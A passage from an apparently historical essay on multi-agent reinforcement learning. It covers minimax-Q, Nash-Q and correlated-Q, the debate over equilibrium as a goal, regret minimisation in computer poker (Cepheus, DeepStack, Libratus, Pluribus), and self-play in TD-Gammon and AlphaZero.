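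The minimax-Q policies did much better against their challengers, but both won less than half of their games, the share a true minimax policy would win because the game is fair. Neither had converged after a million steps. Littman described the stronger one as "beatable but only barely so", which overstates its strength given its win rate of 37.5 per cent. The challenger test estimates exploitability, which suits a method built for the worst case, but it would be a poor measure of how well a policy plays with a partner.

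### Why Littman stopped at zero-sum games

Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* traces the original paper to a video game called sumo that his mentor David Ackley had designed. A good sumo player needs some random behaviour to fool the opponent, and Littman turned to game theory when he realised that Q-learning could not produce it. He was also very interested in the general-sum case, but he had nothing concrete by the deadline, so he restricted the paper to zero-sum games and expected to say more by the next deadline. He later wrote several papers about general-sum games, and he now doubts that anyone can meaningfully solve them.

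Littman's account is one researcher's memory of a decision made long before. It partly supports the idea that contests shaped the field, since he got the problem from a competitive video game and recalls that people wanted to use reinforcement learning on games at the time. But he left cooperation out because he had no method for it, and he told his readers so.

A hasty start also did much less harm in the zero-sum case. Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári proved it two years later. He also discovered that game theorists called his model a "stochastic game" and had proved a convergence result for it in 1953, before anyone had defined the Markov decision process.

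### Nash-Q, friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

In 1998 Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed an extension to general-sum games, Nash-Q. Each agent estimates everybody's payoffs as well as its own, and treats the estimates for a state as the payoff table of a game. It then replaces the minimax value with the payoff in a Nash equilibrium of that table:

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s,\cdot),\dots,Q_n(s,\cdot)\big).$$

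The notation doesn't specify which equilibrium to use. For the two friends deciding between an Italian and a Thai restaurant, the equilibrium payoff to the one who prefers Italian can be 2, 1 or $\tfrac23$. If the two learners use different equilibria, each is estimating the value of an equilibrium that they won't play.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided that choice by using two separate rules, one for friends and one for foes. A learner facing a friend uses the largest entry in its own table, on the assumption that the friend will help to reach it. A learner facing a foe uses the minimax value, as in minimax-Q:

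$$\text{Friend:}\quad V_1(s) \leftarrow \max_{a_1,\,a_2} Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

$$\text{Foe:}\quad V_1(s) \leftarrow \max_{\pi}\,\min_{a_2}\,\sum_{a_1}\pi(a_1)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Both rules give poor answers in the prisoner's dilemma. A suspect using the friend rule expects no time in jail, because the best payoff in the table comes from confessing while the other suspect denies. A suspect using the foe rule expects three years. Neither rule gives the one-year sentence that each suspect could get if they trusted each other.

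Amy Greenwald and colleagues used correlated equilibrium, in which the players act on a shared random signal and none of them gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. The two friends, for instance, could toss a coin to choose the restaurant. Each would then expect 1.5, against $\tfrac23$ if they randomised separately. The update for correlated-Q is

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \mathrm{CE}_i\big(Q_1(s,\cdot),\dots,Q_n(s,\cdot)\big),$$

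where $\mathrm{CE}_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff in a correlated equilibrium of the table. A game can have many of these too, so Greenwald and colleagues suggested several rules for selecting one. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of these algorithms, objected that the agents might have no such signal available when they came to play.

### Why the convergence proofs led back to the extremes

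Q-learning converges because its update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. If no entry in one table differs from the matching entry in another by more than $d$, the largest entries of the two tables also differ by at most $d$, and discounting shrinks that gap to at most $\gamma d$. The same holds for minimax values, because changing every payoff by at most $d$ changes what a player can guarantee by at most $d$. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and repeating it shrinks the errors toward zero.

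An equilibrium payoff can jump. In the game below, $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1 − ε, 2 + ε |
| Defect | 2 + ε, 1 − ε | 1, 1 |

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, defecting is always slightly better, and in the only equilibrium both players get 1. If $\varepsilon = -0.01$, cooperating is always slightly better, and both get 2. The entries differ by at most 0.02 between the two versions, but the equilibrium payoff differs by 1. A small error in the estimates can therefore become a large error in the value of a state, which the learner then passes back to earlier states.

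Hu and Wellman's original convergence proof relied on a lemma that their update is a contraction. Michael Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) identified a flaw in the lemma's proof, gave a counterexample, and provided stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003) guarantees convergence only if the payoff tables that arise during learning meet one of two conditions. Either every table has an outcome that is best for all the players at once, or every table has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which neither player is worse off if the other departs from it.

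Under these conditions, the Nash payoff again cannot jump when the payoff tables change slightly. If one outcome is best for everybody, each player's payoff there is the largest entry in that player's table, which is the value the friend rule uses. At a saddle point, a player's strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does, and the other player's strategy prevents a higher one, so the payoff is the player's minimax value, as in the foe rule.

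Common-interest games contain an outcome that is best for everybody, and zero-sum games have a saddle point. Shoham and colleagues pointed out that natural examples of either condition are hard to find outside these two classes. The condition must also hold for every intermediate table of estimates, which nobody can check in advance.

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games whose tables violated the proof's conditions. It always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents using Nash-Q found a jointly optimal path more often than ordinary Q-learners did, and both agents did better when at least one used Nash-Q than when neither did.

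Shoham and colleagues judged the results on learning "unproblematic" for both zero-sum and common-interest games, and saw the problems in general-sum games. They repeated this assessment three years later. It complicates the claim that researchers' attachment to contests held back work on cooperation. If researchers had simply favoured conflict over cooperation, one would expect work on learning in common-interest games to have lagged too, and these critics did not think it had.

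Their verdict needs some qualification. Minimax-Q had a convergence proof, but Claus and Boutilier, whose 1998 paper was the survey's main example for common-interest games, had only conjectured that their learners converge. Work of this kind also fits best where one designer controls all the agents, and it does not address the harder problem of cooperating with a stranger. Still, the largest gap was in mixed-motive games like the restaurant problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Some recent work is also limited to zero-sum and common-interest games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) establishes convergence in these two classes for agents that learn only from their own payoffs.

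### A field without a question

Shoham and colleagues objected to more than the proofs. They asked, "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" Researchers were using Nash equilibrium both within their algorithms and to judge them, usually by whether copies of an algorithm converged to an equilibrium when they played each other. Shoham and colleagues thought neither use was well justified.

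Unlike a minimax strategy, an equilibrium strategy in a general-sum game offers no guarantee that would give a player a reason to adopt it. When there are several equilibria, the players need outside instructions on which one to play, and with those instructions they hardly need learning to coordinate. An equilibrium of the table for one state may also be a poor guide to a long game, in which a player's action now affects how the others behave later.

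Shoham and colleagues proposed that researchers state which problem they were solving. They described four possible agendas in 2003, and five in a longer article, *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2007.

| Agenda | Question | Name in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | How can learning rules compute properties of a game, such as its equilibria? | (new in 2006) |
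| Descriptive | How do people or other natural agents learn among other learners? | Descriptive |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | Equilibrium agenda |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should several agents with one designer adapt to each other? | Distributed AI agenda |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn in order to do well among a given class of others? | AI agenda |

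In "Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey" (2003), Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager argued that the best question for AI was how a single agent should learn. Minimax-Q answers this question for zero-sum games. Work on common-interest games fits another of their research agendas, in which one designer controls all the agents, but they could not fit Nash-Q into any of the agendas.

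The longer article shows what a focus on equilibrium can miss with a game that two players repeat many times.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player a higher payoff than Up. But a column player who sees Down every time will learn to answer with Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player will learn to answer with Right, and they will get 3 and 2. Both players therefore do better when the row player repeatedly makes what looks like a mistake. Shoham and colleagues concluded that learning among other agents cannot be separated from teaching them.

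A player can also use teaching to bully an opponent. In the game of chicken, each player can yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets 0. A player who always dares will teach an adaptive opponent to yield every time. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can gain from teaching only by misleading the opponent. Littman had warned in 1994 that an opponent could lead a constantly adapting agent into a bad policy and then exploit it.

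Shoham and colleagues found a related problem with no-regret learning, which compares a player's results with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action is always confessing, so a no-regret learner ends up confessing, even against a player who would have rewarded cooperation in later rounds.

### The replies

Peter Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that game theory was too narrow a frame for multiagent learning. One can describe robot soccer as a formal game, but he saw little hope of computing its equilibria with the methods of the time. His other examples included network routing, factory scheduling and city driving, and he thought researchers had to tailor their approach to each problem. He doubted game theory's record even in auctions, one of its celebrated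 applications, because designers had simplified the problem in ways that let bidders exploit the rules.

Stone's reply matters for any account of what AI research neglected, because sorting the literature by type of game can hide cooperative work that nobody described as a game. Several of his examples are of such work, including groups of robots working out their positions together. Researchers can also neglect cooperation itself by choosing the wrong games to study.

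Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, agreed with most of the critique but thought the interesting work lay where the agendas mixed, and compared the field to a stew. They also defended Nash equilibrium as a description of where learning leads. In the model they used, a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the average. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, and let $x$ be the share of the population that denies. Confessing always earns one unit more than denying, so the share changes at the rate

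$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x(1-x).$$

Unless everybody denies at the start, $x$ falls towards zero and the population ends up at the Nash equilibrium. Any resting point that such a population returns to after a small disturbance is a Nash equilibrium. This is a good reason to study equilibria when predicting what learners will do, but not a reason for a designer to aim at them, as the prisoner's dilemma, Tuyls and Parsons's own example, shows.

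The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine saw prediction as the main purpose of the subject. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (2007), they saw little use in asking which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, since economists want to know why play should reach an equilibrium at all. They also argued that the case for teaching opponents is weak in a large population where strangers meet at random. A player there is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so sacrificing payoff now to influence later behaviour brings almost no benefit.

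Fudenberg and Levine also disputed one of the critics' examples, a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants. Shoham and colleagues had noted that the winner claimed to read his opponents' minds instead of randomising. Fudenberg and Levine replied that a winner picked out afterwards proves little, because a population can be in equilibrium as a whole even if none of its members randomises.

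Fudenberg and Levine agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium", and they traced one source of the confusion to the beginnings of game theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had interpreted a solution as the ideal behaviour of players who know everything but, according to Fudenberg and Levine, realised that this interpretation helps only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, as Nash recognised, the players also need some way to coordinate their expectations of each other.

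## Poker and regret minimisation, 1998 to 2019

Computer poker researchers could say what an equilibrium is good for at a time when critics of multi-agent learning were asking that question. They worked mainly on two-player poker, where a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average as long as the players take turns as dealer. The hidden cards and the size of the game made their work difficult.

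Game theorists had studied poker since the field began. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) recall in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that Émile Borel and John von Neumann both wanted a mathematical account of bluffing. Jacob Bronowski later reported a conversation in which von Neumann said that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

### Hidden cards and bluffing

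A small poker game shows why a player has to randomise. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Bob holds a king. Ann is equally likely to draw an ace or a jack, and Bob cannot see which. Ann can bet one more chip or check, in which case the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second.

Ann should always bet with an ace. Bob can hold her to breaking even if she never bets with a jack, by folding whenever she bets, or if she always does, by calling every time. If she bluffs with a fraction $b$ of her jacks, she wins an average of $b$ chips per hand when Bob always folds and $(1-b)/2$ when he always calls. She can guarantee only the smaller of these amounts, which is largest at $b = \tfrac13$, where she averages a third of a chip per hand. Bob can limit her to that average by calling two-thirds of her bets.

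Hidden cards also break the search methods that worked in chess. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. A program that looks one move ahead and expects the opponent to pick each reply a third of the time scores all three of its own moves at zero. It might then play rock every time, and the opponent can switch to paper. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker position depends on what each player's earlier bets imply about their cards, and therefore on the strategy behind those bets.

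### Why researchers chose the two-player game

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Researchers first concentrated on heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. It is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, but it has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

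Even small versions of poker have too many strategies to list in a payoff table. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies. In 1992 Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a method for solving games whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree, and in 2003 a group in Alberta used linear programming on simplified versions of limit hold'em to build the first competitive poker program. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 with heads-up limit hold'em, attracted dozens of research groups and hobbyists.

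People usually play poker in groups of more than two, so popularity explains the choice of two-player poker less well than it explains the choice of chess. The two-player game was smaller and had a clear definition of a solution. Poker is therefore better evidence than chess that researchers chose zero-sum problems for their mathematical properties, although they were choosing between forms of poker, not between poker and a cooperative game.

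### Regret matching

The method that came to dominate computer poker relies on regret. A player's regret for an action is the extra payoff that the player would have earned by choosing it in every past round, if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. If the player chose $a_t$ and the opponent $b_t$ in round $t$, the total regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,b_t) - u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

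where $u$ is the player's payoff. Regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative:

$$p^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(a'),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player picks at random with equal probabilities.

Three unlucky rounds of rock-paper-scissors show how the rule works. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

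| Round | Player | Opponent | Payoff | Total regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the first round, paper would have drawn, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The player therefore leans towards scissors in the second round and loses to rock. That adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. After the third round, the player has lost three times. The opponent has played each move once, so any fixed choice would have earned a total of 0, and the regret for each choice is 3.

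The next probabilities happen to be the equilibrium strategy, but the convergence guarantee applies to the average of the strategies used so far. Over these three rounds, that average is 1/6 rock, 7/18 paper and 4/9 scissors, which is still far from equilibrium.

### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

If both players use regret matching, each one's regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game this is enough to bring their average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $A$ be the row player's payoff table, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the average strategies, and $\hat{v}$ the row player's average payoff. If neither player has an average regret above $\epsilon$, then

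$$\max_x\, x^{\top}A\bar{y} - \hat{v} \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{v} - \min_y\, \bar{x}^{\top}Ay \le \epsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $\hat{v}$:

$$\max_x\, x^{\top}A\bar{y} - \min_y\, \bar{x}^{\top}Ay \le 2\epsilon.$$

The payoff of $\bar{x}$ against $\bar{y}$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching strategies. The step that removes $\hat{v}$ works because one player's average payoff is the negative of the other's. In a general-sum game the two averages need not cancel, so the proof fails.

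### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker has far too many pure strategies for a program to store a regret for each one, as applying regret matching directly would require. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that a program can instead keep separate regrets at each decision point. Their method is called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

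A decision point here is an information set, a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart because they differ only in what the player cannot see. The counterfactual regret for action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$R^T(I,a) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)\,\big[u_i(\sigma^t|_{I\to a},I) - u_i(\sigma^t,I)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the expected payoff from always choosing $a$ at that point and the payoff from the current strategy $\sigma^t$. The weight $\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that play would reach $I$ if player $i$ were trying to get there, given chance and the other player's strategy. The program then repeats the following steps.

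1. It computes these differences at every information set, using both players' current strategies.
2. It adds them to the running totals.
3. It uses regret matching at each information set to set the next strategy.

In the small poker game, suppose Ann starts by bluffing with half her jacks and Bob starts by calling half her bets. When Ann has a jack, a bluff loses half a chip on average, a check loses one, and her current mixture loses three quarters. Her regret is $+\tfrac14$ for bluffing and $-\tfrac14$ for checking, and both are halved because she draws a jack only half the time. She therefore bluffs with every jack in the second iteration, and Bob, by the same calculation, calls every bet. A bluff now loses two chips and a check loses one, which adds $\tfrac12$ to her regret for checking after halving. The totals are then $\tfrac18$ for bluffing and $\tfrac38$ for checking, so in the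 third iteration she bluffs with one jack in four, compared with one in three at equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, and that average regret falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many iterations. The memory required grows only in proportion to the number of information sets and actions.

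Full limit hold'em was still too large to solve in 2007, so "Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical. This version had 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an opponent restricted to the simplified game could win at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy. This result gave little indication of how much an opponent could win in the full game.

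CFR's guarantees are weaker outside two-player zero-sum games. It still drives average regret towards zero in any finite game, and Brown and Sandholm note that it learns to avoid any action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects using CFR will therefore both confess, like other no-regret learners. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that minimising a stronger kind of regret leads to a correlated equilibrium in any game. Mutual confession is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so suspects who minimise this stronger regret will also both confess.

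### Measuring exploitability

A program can compute an approximate equilibrium without anyone knowing how good the approximation is. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),$$

where $v$ is the value of the game to player 1. The strategy that achieves the minimum is the opponent's best response. In the small poker game, $v = \tfrac13$. If Ann never bluffs, Bob's best response is to fold whenever she bets, which leaves her with 0, so her exploitability is $\tfrac13$. If she bluffs with half her jacks, Bob's best response is to call, which leaves her with $\tfrac14$ and an exploitability of $\tfrac1{12}$.

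A computer finds a best response in a large game by holding one player's strategy fixed and working backwards through the game, choosing the opponent's best action at each point given the hands the player might hold. This normally requires a pass through the whole game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made the calculation practical for limit hold'em, so researchers could calculate best responses to the programs that had been winning competitions.

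Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb, and professionals aim to win at least 50. The next table, from Bowling and colleagues, compares some leading programs with Cepheus, which later solved the game.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
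|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 milli-big-blinds per hand against it. Hyperborean 2009 did better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Winning matches was therefore poor evidence that a program was close to equilibrium.

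### Cepheus

In January 2015, the same research group in Alberta announced in *Science* that its program Cepheus had "essentially" solved heads-up limit hold'em. The group used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero so that an action that once looked bad can return as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took 68.5 days and 1,579 iterations on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

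The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined somebody playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands), and always making the best reply to Cepheus. If Cepheus's exploitability were below about 1 mbb per hand, it would still have at least a one in 20 chance of finishing ahead by luck, so a lifetime of perfect play could not reliably show that the strategy was flawed.

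Bowling and colleagues did not report a match against professionals. Visitors to a website played about 3.56 million hands against Cepheus and lost 170 mbb per hand, but most were probably not strong players. The best fifth of the more persistent visitors lost 87 mbb per hand. The claim to have solved the game depends on the best-response calculation, which covers every possible opponent, and not on these results. *Student of Games* (2021) still described limit hold'em as the largest game with hidden information that anyone had solved.

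### DeepStack and Libratus

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, so the two-player game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Earlier programs compressed these into about $10^{14}$ situations and computed a full strategy in advance. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) instead computed a strategy for the current situation each time it had to act.

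1. DeepStack keeps the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given its own play so far. It also keeps an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each hand.
2. When it has to act, it runs CFR on the part of the game just ahead, with only a few bet sizes.
3. At the edge of this search, a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand to each player.
4. DeepStack draws an action from the resulting probabilities, updates its records and discards the rest of the strategy.

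The network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations that the researchers had solved by computer. Its last stage adjusts the two players' estimated values so that they add up to zero, which builds the zero-sum assumption into how the program evaluates a position.

Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in late 2016 and lost an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had requested. DeepStack beat this group by 394 mbb per hand after the correction, and its lead over ten of the 11 was statistically significant. Cash prizes went only to the top three, so the others may have had little reason to play carefully, but the margin was far above the 50 mbb that professionals consider sizable.

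The game was too large to calculate DeepStack's exact exploitability, so Moravčík and colleagues used a limited best response, which can show that a strategy is exploitable but not that it is safe. It beat three leading older programs by more than 3,000 mbb per hand, about four times what a player loses by always folding. It found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by more than 350 mbb per hand. The researchers also proved a theorem that limits the exploitability of their method, but it does not cover DeepStack's restriction to a few bet sizes, which let it play at normal speed.

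Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in the two-player game. The university reported that Libratus beat each of them and won 147 mbb per hand overall. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a method that starts with a precomputed "blueprint" for the whole game and works out finer details during play. Like DeepStack, Libratus has no exact exploitability figure to compare with that of Cepheus. The evidence for both programs is that strong players lost to them, which is weaker than a bound covering all opponents.

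### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of the game. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and equilibria are no longer interchangeable. They illustrate the second problem with lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each seller takes a spot from a different even spacing, they may end up bunched together. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed only to beat strong humans consistently.

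Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy with a form of CFR by playing against copies of itself. This took eight days on one server and cost about $144 at cloud prices. During a hand, it searched a limited distance ahead and allowed each player four ways to continue beyond that point: follow the blueprint, or lean towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided strategy scored badly because the opponents in the search could switch to a continuation that exploited it.

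In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won 48 mbb per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.056, so this result alone is only suggestive. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32.7 mbb per hand with a standard error of 14.9. Together, the two results are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player.

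Brown and Sandholm concluded that their techniques can produce superhuman play in "a wider class of strategic settings" than two-player zero-sum games. The experiment supports this for games with more opponents, but it is much weaker evidence for games in which players can cooperate. Poker forbids collusion, and the professionals were told not to collude (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Everyone also started each hand with the same number of chips, and Pluribus followed a fixed strategy that took no account of who its opponents were. It therefore could not reward or punish a player in a later hand for earlier behaviour, and its copies could not deliberately work together.

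The proof that counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) reaches equilibrium does not cover six-player poker. Without that proof, cooperation might have become important, but the game gives players little scope to cooperate. An algorithm can therefore succeed at six-player poker and still fail in a game like the prisoner's dilemma.

Regret methods may be useful in settings without an opponent. Bowling and colleagues point to work on decisions that hold up under uncertainty, with possible uses in medicine. But planning for the worst case treats uncertainty much like an opponent, so these uses don't show that the methods can help an agent find or keep a partner.

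In MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, Iyad Rahwan, a professor at MIT, called the neglect of interactions that are not zero-sum a "blind spot" of ambitious AI projects. He and his colleagues had tested people and algorithms in simple games including the prisoner's dilemma. At first, people and machines cooperated less often than pairs of people did. When the researchers let players exchange messages from a menu of 19 phrases, such as "Give me another chance", people became about as likely to cooperate with a machine as with another person. In the same article, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence suggested Risk or Diplomacy as harder tests, since both require players to form alliances. Researchers later adapted regret methods to Diplomacy.

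## Self-play from backgammon to StarCraft, 1992 to 2019

Counterfactual regret minimisation is a form of self-play, since the program improves by playing both sides of the game. Gerald Tesauro at IBM had already used self-play to build a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s, without tracking regrets or having a proof that the method would converge.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race between two players who roll dice and can block or send back each other's pieces. A roll has 21 possible results, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program cannot search far ahead the way chess programs do and has to judge positions well instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that learned to do this by playing against itself. Tesauro worked on board games for reasons similar to Shannon's: the games are complex, success is easy to measure,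 and simulating play takes little computation. He mainly wanted to test a method of learning from delayed rewards.

The method, temporal-difference learning, compares successive predictions. If the network's estimate of the outcome rises from one position to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low. Let $Y_t$ be the estimate at step $t$ and $w$ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The update is

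$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. Suppose the network puts White's chances at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70 in three successive positions. The last step is a surprise of 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the second position gets the full correction and the first gets 0.7 of it, as if the surprise had been 0.105. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the next prediction.

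The same network chose the moves for both sides, each time picking the position with the best expected outcome for the player to move. One set of estimates was enough because White's expected gain is Black's expected loss.

The network's weights started at random, so the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. That program had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input to make TD-Gammon 1.0. The textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies* lists the later versions' results against leading human players.

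| Version | Self-play games | Opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Various grandmasters | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 points in 20 games |

These matches are too short to rank the program precisely, because luck with the dice can easily change the score by a few points. Expert analysis is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that it evaluated positions far better than he did. After TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different opening move higher, tournament players also abandoned one that had been standard for 30 years.

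Tesauro thought the dice had helped because they pushed the games into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that seems to work in those positions. Researchers had already seen this happen with self-play in checkers and Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was harder than chess for programs that relied on search, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, programs had to learn to evaluate positions, first from databases of games and later from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from both. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver,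 Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules of the game, and learns by playing against itself.

1. A neural network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program explores a series of continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions so far. How often it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
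3. The program draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and does the same for the other side until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training moves $v$ towards $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the positions in the game, by reducing

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the last term keeps them small.

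5. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and tries it in 60 of 100 continuations. The new target for that move is 0.6. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the value target is 1. Because the search looks ahead, it usually produces better move probabilities than the network alone. Training transfers some of that improvement to the network, which then makes the next search better.

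As in Shannon's evaluation function, a single number describes the position for both players.

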